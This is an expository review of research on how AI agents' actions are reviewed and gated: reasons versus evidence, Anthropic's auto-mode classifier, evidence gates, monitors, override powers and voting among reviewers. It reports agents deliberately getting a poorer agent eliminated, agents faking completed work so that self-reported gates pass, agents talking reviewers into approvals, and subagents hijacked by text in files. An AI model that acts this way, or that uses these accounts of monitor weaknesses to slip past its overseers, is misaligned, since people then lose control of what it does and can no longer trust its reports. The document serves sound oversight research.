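Changing who is penalised for a failure may affect agents' behaviour more than asking them for reasons does. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tests the effect of consequences by varying only the rule for who is penalised. Three agents hold different amounts of a resource and decide how much to put into a common fund. If the fund falls short, the game removes the poorest agent, the richest, a random one or one the agents vote out, or it waits until the end and removes everyone, depending on the rule.

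In 33,924 games with seven models, the average share of agents removed differed by 22 to 58 percentage points between each model's best and worst rules. Waiting until the end was the safest rule for six models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safest rule was removing the richest agent, with 9% of agents lost on average, compared with 48% under the rule of removing the poorest.

The stated reasons hardly reflected that difference. Under both rules, Gemini talked about rank or about exploiting another agent in a little under half of its explanations (44% and 48%). Some explanations were frank. Under the rule against the poorest, one agent wrote that by contributing nothing it would keep another agent poorest and get that agent removed. Writing this down didn't stop the agent from doing it, but a reviewer with the power to refuse the move could have used the explanation.

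Chen also tested GPT-5.1 with the same rule but with instructions that no longer said the poorest agent would lose. In single-round games, removals of the poorest agent fell from 81% to 22%, and average contributions rose from 29% to 129% of what the group needed. Because the payoffs are identical, Chen concludes that naming the loser drives the targeting. But the agents also knew less about those payoffs. A rich agent can safely contribute little if it knows the poorest will lose, but without that information it may expect that it could lose. In three-round games, agents could work out the rule from the first removal, and the poorest agent was the victim in 65% of games.

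Chen's results show that consequences can have a large effect, but not that the effect is larger than that of asking for reasons, because none of the reported comparisons varies whether reasons are requested. The size of the effect in a simple game is also weak evidence of its size in handling refunds. A badly chosen penalty can redirect an agent's effort, though, and that does seem relevant. If the shop charged every wrong refund to whichever agent had the smallest budget left, the others would have less reason to check their own work.

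### Agents that must justify actions to one another

None of these five studies directly tests mandatory justification among cooperating agents. Chen's agents had a common fund, but their standard instructions were to survive and become the richest. The agents in the prisoner's dilemma exchanged reasons in a game that rewarded betrayal. In the other three studies, models made choices or carried out tasks without a partner to whom they owed an explanation.

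A direct test would give the planner, specialist and executor the same tasks with and without a requirement to give reasons, and count the bad actions they propose before any checkpoint can block them. It would also have to withhold the reviewer's feedback from the agents, at least at first. Otherwise, bad proposals might fall because the specialist has learned what the reviewer refuses, not because it had to give reasons.

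Until someone runs such a test, the shop has a modest reason to have the specialist fill in the "damaged items" field before it recommends an amount. This takes little extra work and gives the entry a chance to affect the recommendation. If the shop asks for the explanation after the specialist has settled on €120, the specialist will probably just justify that amount.

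## How far should a reviewer rely on the reasons it is given?

The clerk has to decide how much weight to give the specialist's reasons. Suppose the specialist recommends €120 and adds, "The customer confirmed by phone that both items broke." If this is true, it settles the case, and the clerk could not have learned it from the order or the customer's message. If the specialist invented the call or confused two customers, the same sentence leads the clerk to approve a payment they would otherwise have questioned.

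How much weight a reviewer should give a reason depends on how much more often that kind of reason comes with good actions than with bad ones. If a share *g* of acceptable refunds and a share *b* of bad refunds come with a certain kind of support, seeing that support multiplies the odds that a refund is bad by *b*/*g*. In the shop's figures, 5% of proposed refunds were bad. The shares below are invented, but they reflect the plausible assumption that a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost anything.

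| What the clerk finds | Among good refunds | Among bad refunds | Chance that this refund is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing explanation | 95% | 90% | 4.7% |
| No convincing explanation | 5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| A record confirming the damage | 90% | 5% | 0.3% |
| No such record | 10% | 95% | 33% |

The clerk should refuse when the chance of harm exceeds 20%, so only the missing record should lead to a refusal, and the explanation hardly matters either way. But a reviewer may treat a convincing explanation as if it were a record, and model reviewers are prone to this too. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's account of its own work can lead a model judge to rate the work higher than it deserves.

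### What Anthropic hides from its reviewer

Auto mode's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything else the agent wrote, including its descriptions of the calls, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, because an attacker's instructions usually get in through files and web pages.

Anthropic compromised by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls. The classifier did worse on the test set of actions that overstepped the user's wishes when it also read the agent's messages and the tool results. When it read the tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

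This is useful evidence from a deployed system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and it added the agent's messages and the tool results together, so either could have caused the decline. Its explanation is that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. If length caused most of the decline, a one-line justification might do little harm.

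The compromise also leaves the classifier without information it sometimes needs. If a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. The classifier would see enough to judge the original refund, since the customer's message names no broken item and the tool call pays for two, but it would not see enough if the customer really had phoned.

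### Fixing the acceptable evidence in advance

A reviewer can avoid this choice between trusting and ignoring the agent if it has something to check. PRIME, the system by Khosravi and Huo that fixes in advance which evidence can justify which conclusion, calls each sufficient combination of checks an evidence route. In their example, a company decides whether a report of a software vulnerability is ready for investigation. The report can qualify by either of two routes. Suppose the agent has made three checks so far:

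| Condition | Route 1 | Route 2 | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report has a description | required | required | true |
| It has a severity rating | required | – | true |
| A curator has reviewed the security advisory | required | – | false |
| The report refers to a published advisory | – | required | not yet checked |
| The reference includes a web address | – | required | not yet checked |

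PRIME allows a conclusion only if the program has recorded every condition as met on at least one route to that conclusion or a stronger one. The missing curator review closes route 1. An agent might still argue that a severe vulnerability deserves investigation, but the program checks only the recorded results, so the argument doesn't change the outcome. The agent might also give up too early, so PRIME points it to the two open checks on route 2. If both succeed, the company accepts the report. If either fails, PRIME reports the strongest conclusion the results support, such as that the report has a description.

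Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records on software security, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent that could see the routes and its own results but had no gate to pass reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of tasks. In 67 cases its conclusion contradicted results it had already recorded. With PRIME there were no unjustified conclusions, but this follows from the design, because the benchmark scored conclusions by the same rules the gate enforced.

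The usefulness scores are more informative. They run from 0 to 100 and reward the strongest conclusion that is also correct.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent sees the rules, no gate | 38.0 |
| Gate only refuses | 30.1 |
| Gate also directs the agent to open checks | 45.5 |
| Program also runs the remaining checks itself | 59.2 |

The last score is the highest these tasks allow. With refusal alone, the agent was less useful than with no gate, because it tended to stop at a weak conclusion. The improvement came from using the same rules to decide what to check next.

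PRIME's protection largely disappears when a model has to judge the evidence. On 240 tasks that replaced some exact checks with readings of text, PRIME reported unsupported conclusions on 4.6%, compared with 4.2% for the agent without a gate. Once the program has recorded a misreading as a fact, the gate accepts it. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement lowered the rate to 0.8%, but it added about 1.2 model calls per task and made the system slightly less useful.

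The rules can also be wrong. Khosravi and Huo had a model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into evidence routes, then applied them to 1,999 real registrations. Seventy conclusions went further than an independent tracker supported. Fifty-five of those involved a certificate that can extend the reporting deadline, and the model had left that certificate out of the rules.

The shop could write routes for a toaster refund, such as a photograph of the damage or a courier's damage report. A program can look up the courier's report, but someone still has to judge whether the photograph shows a broken toaster.

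### Checking files instead of progress reports

Agents' reasons often include claims about work done, such as "I have reviewed all the files." *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes down what it says it has finished, and the software running the task keeps a separate record of progress that the agent can't change. At the end of each stage, a program checks for the files that the work should have produced. If any are missing, the program sends the agent a list of them and has it repeat the stage.

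Huang and colleagues asked agents to audit the security of a program that had a deeply hidden flaw in how it checked users' identities. To find the flaw, an agent had to decompile the program into readable code and then examine the resulting files.

| Arrangement | Files decompiled | Files examined | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long set of instructions | 6 | 6 | no |
| Work divided into stages | 0 | 0 | no |
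| Stages with gates that rely on the agent's own report | 25,232 | 19 | no |
| StateGate | 178 | 178 | yes |

The third arrangement had gates, but they relied on the agent to say whether it had finished each stage's work. The agent produced a huge number of files and looked at almost none of them.

The test covers only one task, so it shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often StateGate prevents it. StateGate examined 100% of its files, but it had far fewer to examine, so the absolute numbers, 178 files against 19, make a fairer comparison. StateGate also started a separate agent for each stage, with only that stage's instructions and tools, and this may have helped as much as the file checks did.

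A file on disk shows only that the agent produced something, which it can do without understanding what it read. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent forced to read the right code can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Their method also keeps requirements in ordinary prose if meeting them would leave no lasting trace. A program could confirm that the shop's specialist opened the customer's photograph, but not that the specialist paid attention to which appliance was cracked.

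### Showing what a command does

The effects of an action can be better evidence than any description of it. Caper runs each command in an isolated copy of the working environment and gives its model reviewer a short report of the files that changed, the network connections the command attempted, what it printed, and any protected files it read, such as those holding passwords. The median size of the report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full technical trace of a command.

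To test whether this helps, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless request runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a reviewer who sees only the request and command can't tell which version is dangerous.

| What the reviewer reads | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
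|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More dialogue made the reviewer more cautious about every command, which reduced harm but also blocked more safe commands. Having the model predict the effects from the command and its files didn't fix the false blocks, apparently because it remained uncertain about its predictions. The reviewer could tell the dangerous tasks from their safe twins when it was given the observed effects.

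When the reviewer could already see the effects, also showing it the dialogue seems to have made its reviews worse, since harm rose from one task to eight. This fits Anthropic's finding that more text can make a reviewer worse, but the result here comes from a single run of each task. The dialogue also had little to contribute in these tasks, because the hidden damage was never part of the request. When a user does want to delete source files, the effects alone would look alarming, and the reviewer would need to know what the user asked for.

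In one case, the user asked the agent to migrate a database with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, and it deleted three tables. Caper's reviewer saw the database shrink from 32 to 20 kilobytes and refused. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that performed the migration.

The usefulness of observed effects still depends on the reviewer's competence. With a weaker model as reviewer, they cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report also describes only one run, and a program may behave differently the next time. Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the check. Payments can't be tried out first, so the shop could show the clerk a calculated preview, in which €120 leaves the account and the customer keeps a working €80 kettle.

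### Reports that point to their evidence

After an agent has worked for hours, nobody can review every step, so the reviewer has to rely on a summary. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors, models that pick out important decisions the agent made without asking and show the user where to verify them.

Their method first organises the record without using a model. It groups each request with the actions that followed and the agent's response, and links each item to its source. The monitor then reads the organised record and flags decisions for the user to check.

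One test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. Eight models acted as monitors and saw only what came before the objection. They pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34–55% of sessions when given the raw record. Every model did better with the organised record, and the range rose to 37–61%. Even the best monitors found none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions.

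Finding the evidence is also easier than understanding it. In another test, Sun and colleagues altered software so that it no longer behaved as documented but still passed its existing tests. The organised record raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered code from 0.46 to 0.67 out of 1, but the model's score for explaining the change stayed at 0.60.

Sun and colleagues also added these reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in five research tasks based on known problems. In one, material derived from the validation data had leaked into the training data and produced an apparent improvement. With the reviews, Codex traced the leak, told the user and kept the original version. In another, the plan named two goals without ranking them, so Codex asked the user, who chose accuracy. Without the reviews, Codex disclosed none of the five problems. The cases show what reporting to the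 user can achieve when there is a problem, but not how often it would interrupt users needlessly.

### Should reviewers justify their own verdicts?

If agents rationalise, model reviewers may too, and their explanations could make poor decisions look careful. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with five small open models that judged pairs of summaries.

In most of the tests, one model had written both summaries with the same content, so neither should have won. The experimenters attributed one summary to a language model and the other to older software. They first attached these labels the wrong way round, collected a verdict, then corrected the labels. The summaries stayed the same, so a judge that relied on their text had no reason to change its verdict.

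| What the judge had to do | Verdicts that changed after the correction |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict with a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Assess four criteria, then give a verdict | 76–82% |
| Quote evidence for each criterion, lock those notes, score from them, then give a verdict | 5–22% |

Tapwal and colleagues found that fixing the evidence before any verdict made a large difference, while asking for more structured reasons made almost none. With only a summary's style changed, the judges were more biased when they assessed criteria than when they gave a direct verdict. The altered summary's chance of winning rose by 8–14 percentage points with criteria, by 4–11 with a direct verdict, and by at most 2 when the evidence was fixed first. The judges also substantially rewrote their explanations when the labels changed, even where the verdict stayed the same.

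Judges that locked their evidence called more pairs a tie, which could explain some of their stability. But judges that used criteria without locking also called most pairs a tie when they saw no labels, and they still changed their verdicts about 80% of the time. More seriously, no condition asked the judges again without changing the labels, so some reversals may have come from being asked twice. The study also reports no confidence intervals, and nobody knows whether the result holds for stronger models or for decisions about actions.

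On this evidence, requiring reviewers to explain their verdicts is of little use by itself. It is more useful if they must record the evidence first. The shop's reviewer could note what the order, the photograph and the customer's message establish, lock those notes, and only then read the specialist's argument. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses a narrower rule that requires a model reviewer to cite evidence only when it corrects the agent.

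### What free-text reasons are still good for

Some of what a reviewer needs to know exists only in the agent's account. A €40 payment could be a refund for the toaster or compensation for a late delivery, and the shop may have different rules for each. The clerk can't tell from the amount which one the specialist meant, and needs the stated purpose to know which rule to apply and which records to look up.

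Free-text reasons can also expose honest misunderstandings. Anthropic lists these among the main threats, for example when an agent thinks that only tests use a resource that other people depend on. If the agent writes "deleting the test database", a reviewer who checks what the database is used for will find the mistake and can correct the agent. From the command alone, the reviewer could not tell that the agent was mistaken, or why. But a reviewer who trusts the sentence without checking will approve the deletion more readily than if the agent had written nothing.

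An agent's reasoning can reveal a problem even when its action looks ordinary. Anthropic therefore sees monitoring that reasoning as a complement to auto mode, which evaluates only the action. In the Hugging Face incident, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, which would have given a monitor a clear reason to alert someone.

If the shop later discovers a wrong refund, the specialist's note can also show whether the specialist misread the policy or relied on something another agent passed on. Stated reasons often don't match what caused a decision, so an auditor shouldn't treat the note as a reliable account of how the specialist chose €120, but it does record what the clerk read before approving the refund.

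*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to keep this information without trusting it. Its review screen would separate facts the system has verified from summaries the model supplied. For the refund, the verified part would list the two items, their prices and the order date. The claim about the phone call would appear separately until someone found the call in the shop's records. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers treat the two parts differently. Hossain and colleagues varied the facts on their approval screens and how they arranged them, but not whether the agent's reasons appeared.

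A stricter rule would let unverified text count against an action but never in its favour. The specialist could no longer persuade a reviewer to pay €120, though its note might still reveal a mistake. But an agent that openly describes its doubts would be refused more often than one that writes very little. If developers trained agents to avoid refusals, the agents might learn to leave out their doubts.

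## What should a reviewer be allowed to decide, and how do several reviewers combine?

Suppose the shop's reviewer thinks the refund should be €40, not €120. If the reviewer can only advise, the executor still sets the amount. If it has a veto, it can block the €120 refund but can't pay €40 instead. If it can replace the decision, it can pay the €40.

The executor may ignore a reviewer's advice, as the analyst in Singh and Pawar's financial chain often seems to have done. A wrong veto delays money that the shop owes. A reviewer who can replace decisions can correct a bad refund or spoil a good one in a single step.

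### Overruling with and without evidence

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, measured the value of the power to replace decisions. In one task, an agent chose among seven policies for seven groups of people. It had to find the best policy for all the groups together among those acceptable to one protected group. In a second task, it chose among seven packages of public projects. It had to find the package with the largest total benefit among those that fit a budget and reached enough people in a protected group.

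Ali gave the reviewer three kinds of proposal: the best option, an option that broke the rule, and an option that kept the rule but wasn't the best. The reviewer wrote one response to each, and Ali then applied two different rules to that same response:

- Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation took effect whenever the software could read it.
- Under the evidence gate, it took effect only if the reviewer had also filled in a record showing that the proposal broke the rule and the replacement didn't. A program checked the figures in that record.

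The reviewers were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. In the policy task, broad override let each of them turn 85 of 96 correct proposals into worse ones. The evidence gate stopped all of these changes.

The table shows how many percentage points the evidence gate added to the share of decisions that ended with the best option, compared with broad override.

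| Task | Reviewer | Proposal was the best option | Proposal broke the rule | Proposal was permitted but not the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Projects | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Projects | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

The direction of most of these effects follows from the rules alone, but the experiment was needed to measure their size. For example, the evidence gate never changes a proposal that complies with the rule, so it can't make the best option worse or a mediocre one better.

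In the policy task, the gains from limiting reviewers' power are large partly because the reviewers were so poor. Over all 288 reviews, broad override ended with the best policy 23 times with Qwen and 24 times with Mistral, while picking at random would have found it about 41 times.

The project task is more informative because the reviewers were much better at it. When Mistral received a package that was permitted but not the best, it found the best one in 87.5% of cases. When it received the best package, it kept it in only 59.4%. Qwen's figures were 51.0% and 40.6%. Both models were less likely to end up with the best package when they started with it, as if they treated a request for review as a reason to change something.

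### Which rule wins overall

Whether the evidence gate is worth having depends on how common each kind of proposal is. Ali adds up the three effects, each multiplied by its share of the proposals:

Δ = π<sub>C</sub>δ<sub>C</sub> + π<sub>V</sub>δ<sub>V</sub> + π<sub>U</sub>δ<sub>U</sub>

Here π is a share and δ an effect, for correct proposals (C), violations (V) and permitted but suboptimal proposals (U). If all three are equally common, Qwen's results in the project task give

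(59.4 − 2.1 − 51.0) / 3 = +2.1 points,

which is too small to tell from chance. If 80% of proposals are correct and the other two kinds make up 10% each, the result is

0.8 × 59.4 − 0.1 × 2.1 − 0.1 × 51.0 = +42.2 points.

With Mistral as the reviewer, equal shares give −15.6 points, and the 80% mixture gives about +24. If no proposal breaks the rule, the evidence gate helps when more than 46% of proposals are correct with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral. The threshold is higher for Mistral because it is better at improving mediocre proposals, so restricting it loses more of those improvements.

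Ali also let the models write their own proposals in the policy task. Qwen produced 8 correct proposals, 14 violations and 74 that were permitted but not the best, while Mistral produced 4, 3 and 89. With these shares and the earlier effects, the formula predicts +5.8 points for Qwen and −2.1 for Mistral, and Ali measured +6.3 and −2.1. The formula's predictions were therefore close for a different mix of proposals, though the 96 tasks and the reviewers were the same.

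The formula counts every decision that misses the best option as equally bad, but breaking a rule may do far more harm than missing an improvement. In the project task with equal shares, the evidence gate raised the percentage of decisions that kept the rule by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral. A designer who cares mainly about the rule might therefore choose the gate even for Mistral, where it makes the best option less likely to be chosen.

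Most of the shop's proposed refunds are acceptable, which favours restricting the reviewer. The shop could let the reviewer cut €120 to €40 only if the reviewer names the item the customer never reported broken and the policy clause that excludes it. When no rule requires an improvement, Ali suggests sending it to a second vote or a person, but hasn't tested this. The experiment also used choices from short tables, where a program can always determine whether a proposal breaks the rule.

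### Giving the reviewer a way to leave things alone

Under broad override, the reviewer was always asked for a recommendation. It could recommend the original proposal, but the form may have encouraged it to change something. Ali therefore ran another test, on 48 of the policy tasks, in which the reviewer had to choose whether to retain, replace or escalate the proposal. The proposal changed only if the reviewer explicitly chose to replace it.

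| Proposals | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| 48 correct | Kept all 48 | Replaced all 48 with worse options |
| 48 that broke the rule | Repaired 27 | Repaired 47 |
| 48 permitted but not the best | Kept all 48 | Improved 30 to the best option; turned 5 into violations |

With the new form, Qwen stopped spoiling correct proposals, but it also stopped improving mediocre ones and left 19 violations in place. Mistral spoiled more correct proposals than before. Neither model escalated any cases, although both made many mistakes that escalation could have prevented.

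Adding the evidence requirement to this form made no difference to Qwen's results. For Mistral, it preserved all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, but it also eliminated the 30 improvements. The word "retain" on the form was not enough protection for Mistral, though a developer who had tested only Qwen might assume it was.

### One approval or all of them

A team that doesn't trust a single reviewer can add a second, but it then has to decide whose approval counts. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of decision-makers affects how their errors combine. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval from one office and then from a higher one. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it. Their example is a market, where one firm may take up a new product idea that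 another has rejected. A polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy does.

Suppose each reviewer misses 17% of bad refunds, as auto mode's classifier did with overreaching actions in Anthropic's test, and refuses 2.5% of good ones. If their errors are independent and both must approve, a bad refund gets through only if both miss it:

0.17 × 0.17 = 2.9%

A good refund must now pass both reviewers, so the false-block rate rises to 1 − 0.975² = 4.9%. If one reviewer's approval is enough, the shop refuses a good refund only when both reviewers do, which happens 0.06% of the time, but it pays 1 − 0.83² = 31.1% of the bad ones.

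Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, cover all the rules in between. If each of *n* reviewers approves an action with probability *p*, and the system requires at least *k* approvals, it allows the action with probability

*h* = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*<sup>*j*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*j*</sup>, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*. For bad refunds, *p* is 0.17, and for good ones it is 0.975. The last column below uses the shop's earlier figures: 50 bad refunds per 1,000, €80 lost on each bad refund paid, and €20 lost on each good refund refused.

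| Rule | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds refused | Loss per 1,000 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 17.0% | 2.5% | €1,155 |
| Both of two must approve | 2.9% | 4.9% | €1,054 |
| Either of two may approve | 31.1% | 0.06% | €1,256 |
| All of three must approve | 0.5% | 7.3% | €1,409 |
| Two of three must approve | 7.7% | 0.2% | €343 |

With three reviewers, requiring everyone's approval costs the shop more than having a single reviewer, even though it sounds safest. Majority rule does best here because it reduces both kinds of error.

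The ranking of the rules changes for the deletion of a database without a backup. With one wrong request in 10,000, a loss of €500,000 and the same €20 for a wrong refusal, the expected cost per request is €3.88 under the majority rule and €1.71 under unanimity. Sah and Stiglitz show that at least a majority should have to approve if approving everything would lose money on average and reviewers approve bad projects more often than they refuse good ones. Both conditions hold for the deletion. Only the second holds for refunds, because approving everything would be profitable, so the shop has to calculate the expected cost of each rule.

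These losses leave out the reviewers' time, which is central to Sah and Stiglitz's analysis. A hierarchy saves work because the second reviewer sees only what the first has approved. A majority rule can also save work if the third reviewer is called in only when the first two disagree, which would happen with about 60 of the 1,000 refunds. The shop would then need about 1,060 more reviews than with a single reviewer, and would save €812. The extra reviews are worthwhile if each costs less than about €0.77, which rules out the clerk, at €1 per review, but not a cheap model.

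The shop can also end up with a polyarchy by accident. If an agent can resubmit a refused refund to a different reviewer, either reviewer can approve it, regardless of the official rule.

### When the second opinion isn't independent

The 2.9% depends on the reviewers making independent errors. With identical blind spots, two of them still miss 17%. In between, suppose the second reviewer reaches the same verdict as the first automatically in a share *c* of cases, because of a shared blind spot or because it copies, and judges independently in the rest. With a miss rate of *m* each, they both miss

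*cm* + (1 − *c*)*m*²

of bad actions. If *c* is just 0.2, this comes to 5.7%, about twice the independent figure. At 0.5 it is 9.9%.

Models can lose their independence just from being told that somebody disagrees. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave eight models, in twelve settings, the role of an auditor at a fictional manufacturer. In one case the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team's calculation came to nearly $2 million. The agent made its own estimate, then received a message that somebody considered it too high or too low, with no reason or new evidence. Wang analysed 9,050 second answers, including those from a control in which the agent only had to confirm or revise its estimate.

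Compared with that control, a challenge from the partner in charge of the audit significantly moved the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. A challenge from a colleague of equal rank did so in seven, as did one from a reviewer at another firm, but only three of the seven results for the colleague remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

The outside reviewer's bare disagreement changed none of GPT-6 Astra's estimates, 11–22% of those from the other GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 72–99% of those from Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemma and Qwen. Qwen's results are harder to interpret because its estimates also drifted in the control.

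The agents seem to have resisted people with an obvious interest in the result and deferred to people without one. None of the GPT-6 models, Opus or Sonnet ever gave way when the manufacturer's own finance chief pushed for a lower estimate, which would have suited the company. A hint about a promotion or a job made agents more likely to report the matter. This pattern is sensible up to a point, but a reviewer with no stake in the result can still be wrong.

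Wang warns that two checks can become one. If the agent adopts the reviewer's opinion, the file shows two parties agreeing when only one has made a judgement. The agents' explanations usually hide this, because agents that changed their estimates mostly worked out the new figure from the case documents and seldom mentioned the challenge. The warning is well founded for Haiku and Gemma but hardly applies to Astra.

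The study also can't show that the revisions were mistakes, since its cases have no correct estimate. The GPT-6 models and Opus moved only towards the more cautious figure, usually back to about what the audit team expected. The challengers were supposedly human, so agents reviewing one another may not converge in the same way. Wang proposes telling agents to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but does not test this instruction.

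A simpler protection is to hide the reviewers' verdicts from one another until all of them have decided. In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) simulated 100 agents voting on what to add to a shared knowledge base, with five reviewers for each item. Some agents judged honestly, while others approved everything, sabotaged the vote or copied the reviewer with the best reputation. With hidden votes, 82.6% of the accepted items met the quality standard, compared with 74.4% when votes were visible. The gap grew from 8.2 to 8.6 points when Johnson added more hostile agents. Giving more weight to reviewers with a good record added 3.2 points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the harsher one.

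Johnson used no language models in the simulation and wrote the rules for how the agents vote, including the agents that copy. The 8 points therefore depend on those rules and don't measure how often real models copy. Johnson also replayed 202,315 human ratings from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X. Hiding votes made no difference there, but it was unlikely to, because the raters already didn't readily see one another's ratings.

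Hidden votes are still easy to justify because they add little overhead and stop reviewers from copying each other. But they don't remove blind spots reviewers already have, and Johnson acknowledges that agents running on the same model will share these under any voting rule. Weighting votes by reputation could make shared blind spots worse. In the simulation, a reviewer gains reputation mainly by voting with the weighted majority, so a reviewer who notices something all the others miss would lose influence, at least until a later dispute proved it right.

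### Why an average can cancel a veto

All these reviewers answer the same question. A large order from the shop's stock agent might instead have to pass three gates, each with a different question: whether the agent has permission to place the order, whether the budget can cover it, and whether the data behind it are sound. A good score on one question doesn't make up for failure on another, so an affordable order is still forbidden if the agent has no permission to place it.

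Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, works out when a combined score can override a gate's refusal. Suppose each gate scores an action from 0 (refuse) to 1, and the system allows the action if the weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights, reaches a threshold. When one gate refuses, the sum can't exceed the total weight of the other gates. The system can therefore allow an action that some gate has refused exactly when the threshold is no higher than the largest sum the gates can reach with one of them at zero.

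If permission has a weight of 0.2 and budget and data have 0.4 each, an order without permission can score 0.8, and with a threshold of 0.7 the shop places it. The threshold has to be above 0.8 for every gate to have a veto, but then the system also refuses an order that scores 0.75 on all three questions, even though no gate refused it.

Besanson tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds on every possible set of answers from three gates. At least one gate held the action back in 98 of those sets, but the worst combination still allowed it in 48 of them. Using the strictest answer from any gate instead prevents approvals from outweighing a refusal. Weighted scores are still useful for choosing between orders that have passed all the gates.

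### When one gate's repair undoes another's approval

Even the strictest-answer rule fails if one gate changes an action after another gate has approved it. In Besanson's simulation, which uses real retail data with planted errors, the data gate can replace a wrong price with a trusted one. The permission gate approved one order worth 31.06 at the wrong price, which was under the agent's limit of 35.54. The data gate then corrected the price, which raised the order's value to 40.02 and put it over the limit.

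When all the gates checked only the original order, 239 of 10,164 orders in one run went ahead despite exceeding the limit. Besanson had set each of these limits between the wrong value and the correct one, so the result shows that the failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The solution is to repair the order, recalculate everything that depends on the repair, and send the repaired order through every gate again. With this procedure, no order broke any gate's rule in any of 30 runs. The procedure guarantees this only if repairs don't keep triggering further repairs and nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action.

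When two gates make repairs, it also matters which goes first. Suppose the stock agent tries to order 20 toasters, the price in its records is €20, the true price is €40 and the budget is €400. If the data gate goes first, it corrects the price, and the budget gate then cuts the order to 10 toasters. If the budget gate goes first, it calculates a total of €400, which is within budget, and changes nothing. The data gate then corrects the price, and the order costs €800. A final check would stop that order, but the shop would get no toasters instead of 10. In Besanson's test of the two repairs, which one went first changed the result in 86 of 243 cases.

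Besanson also planted prices that were wrong but plausible, and the three gates together caught none of them. A gate that makes repairs can spread such errors, because it takes its reference prices from earlier orders that passed. In the simulation of daily orders, it replaced an average of 14.7 prices per run with wrong ones. When it accepted a new reference price only after three consecutive matching readings, the average fell to 0.2. The drawback is that when a supplier really did change a price, the gate would keep treating the old one as correct until the third reading.

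## What keeps an approval valid as work passes between agents?

In Besanson's simulation, one gate changed an order after another gate had approved it. Handoffs create many more chances for this, because the next agent may split, rename, reformat or redirect the work before acting on it. The approval on file may then no longer match the action.

Suppose a clerk approves a €40 refund for a broken toaster. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) ties each such permission to five things, and a change in any of them should cancel it.

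| Part of the permission | What the clerk approved | A change that should cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The toaster on this order | The executor adds the kettle |
| Operation | A refund | The executor sends a new toaster instead |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | A bank account from a later email |
| Acting party | The shop's executor | An agent at an outside payment firm |
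| Policy version | The thirty-day policy | The shop has switched to fourteen days |

If the record says only "approved", a gate can't tell any of these cases from the refund that the clerk agreed to.

### When an agent's instruction looks like the user's

An agent often starts another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its work. The subagent receives its task where a user's message would normally appear, so if the shop's planner writes "refund €120", the executor can't see that the planner chose the amount.

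In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier reviews only the actions that could do real damage. When one agent delegates a task to a subagent, a classifier that looked only at the subagent's work would mistake the first agent's instruction for the user's and treat the whole task as authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore also checks the task when it is delegated, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words, and can refuse it.

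The classifier runs again when the subagent finishes and reviews everything it did, because text in a file or on a web page may have hijacked the subagent along the way. If the classifier finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but still passes them to the first agent, whereas the check at delegation can block the work. Anthropic's published error rates don't show how well either check works.

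Auto mode's known mistakes suggest the check at delegation is difficult. The classifier sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

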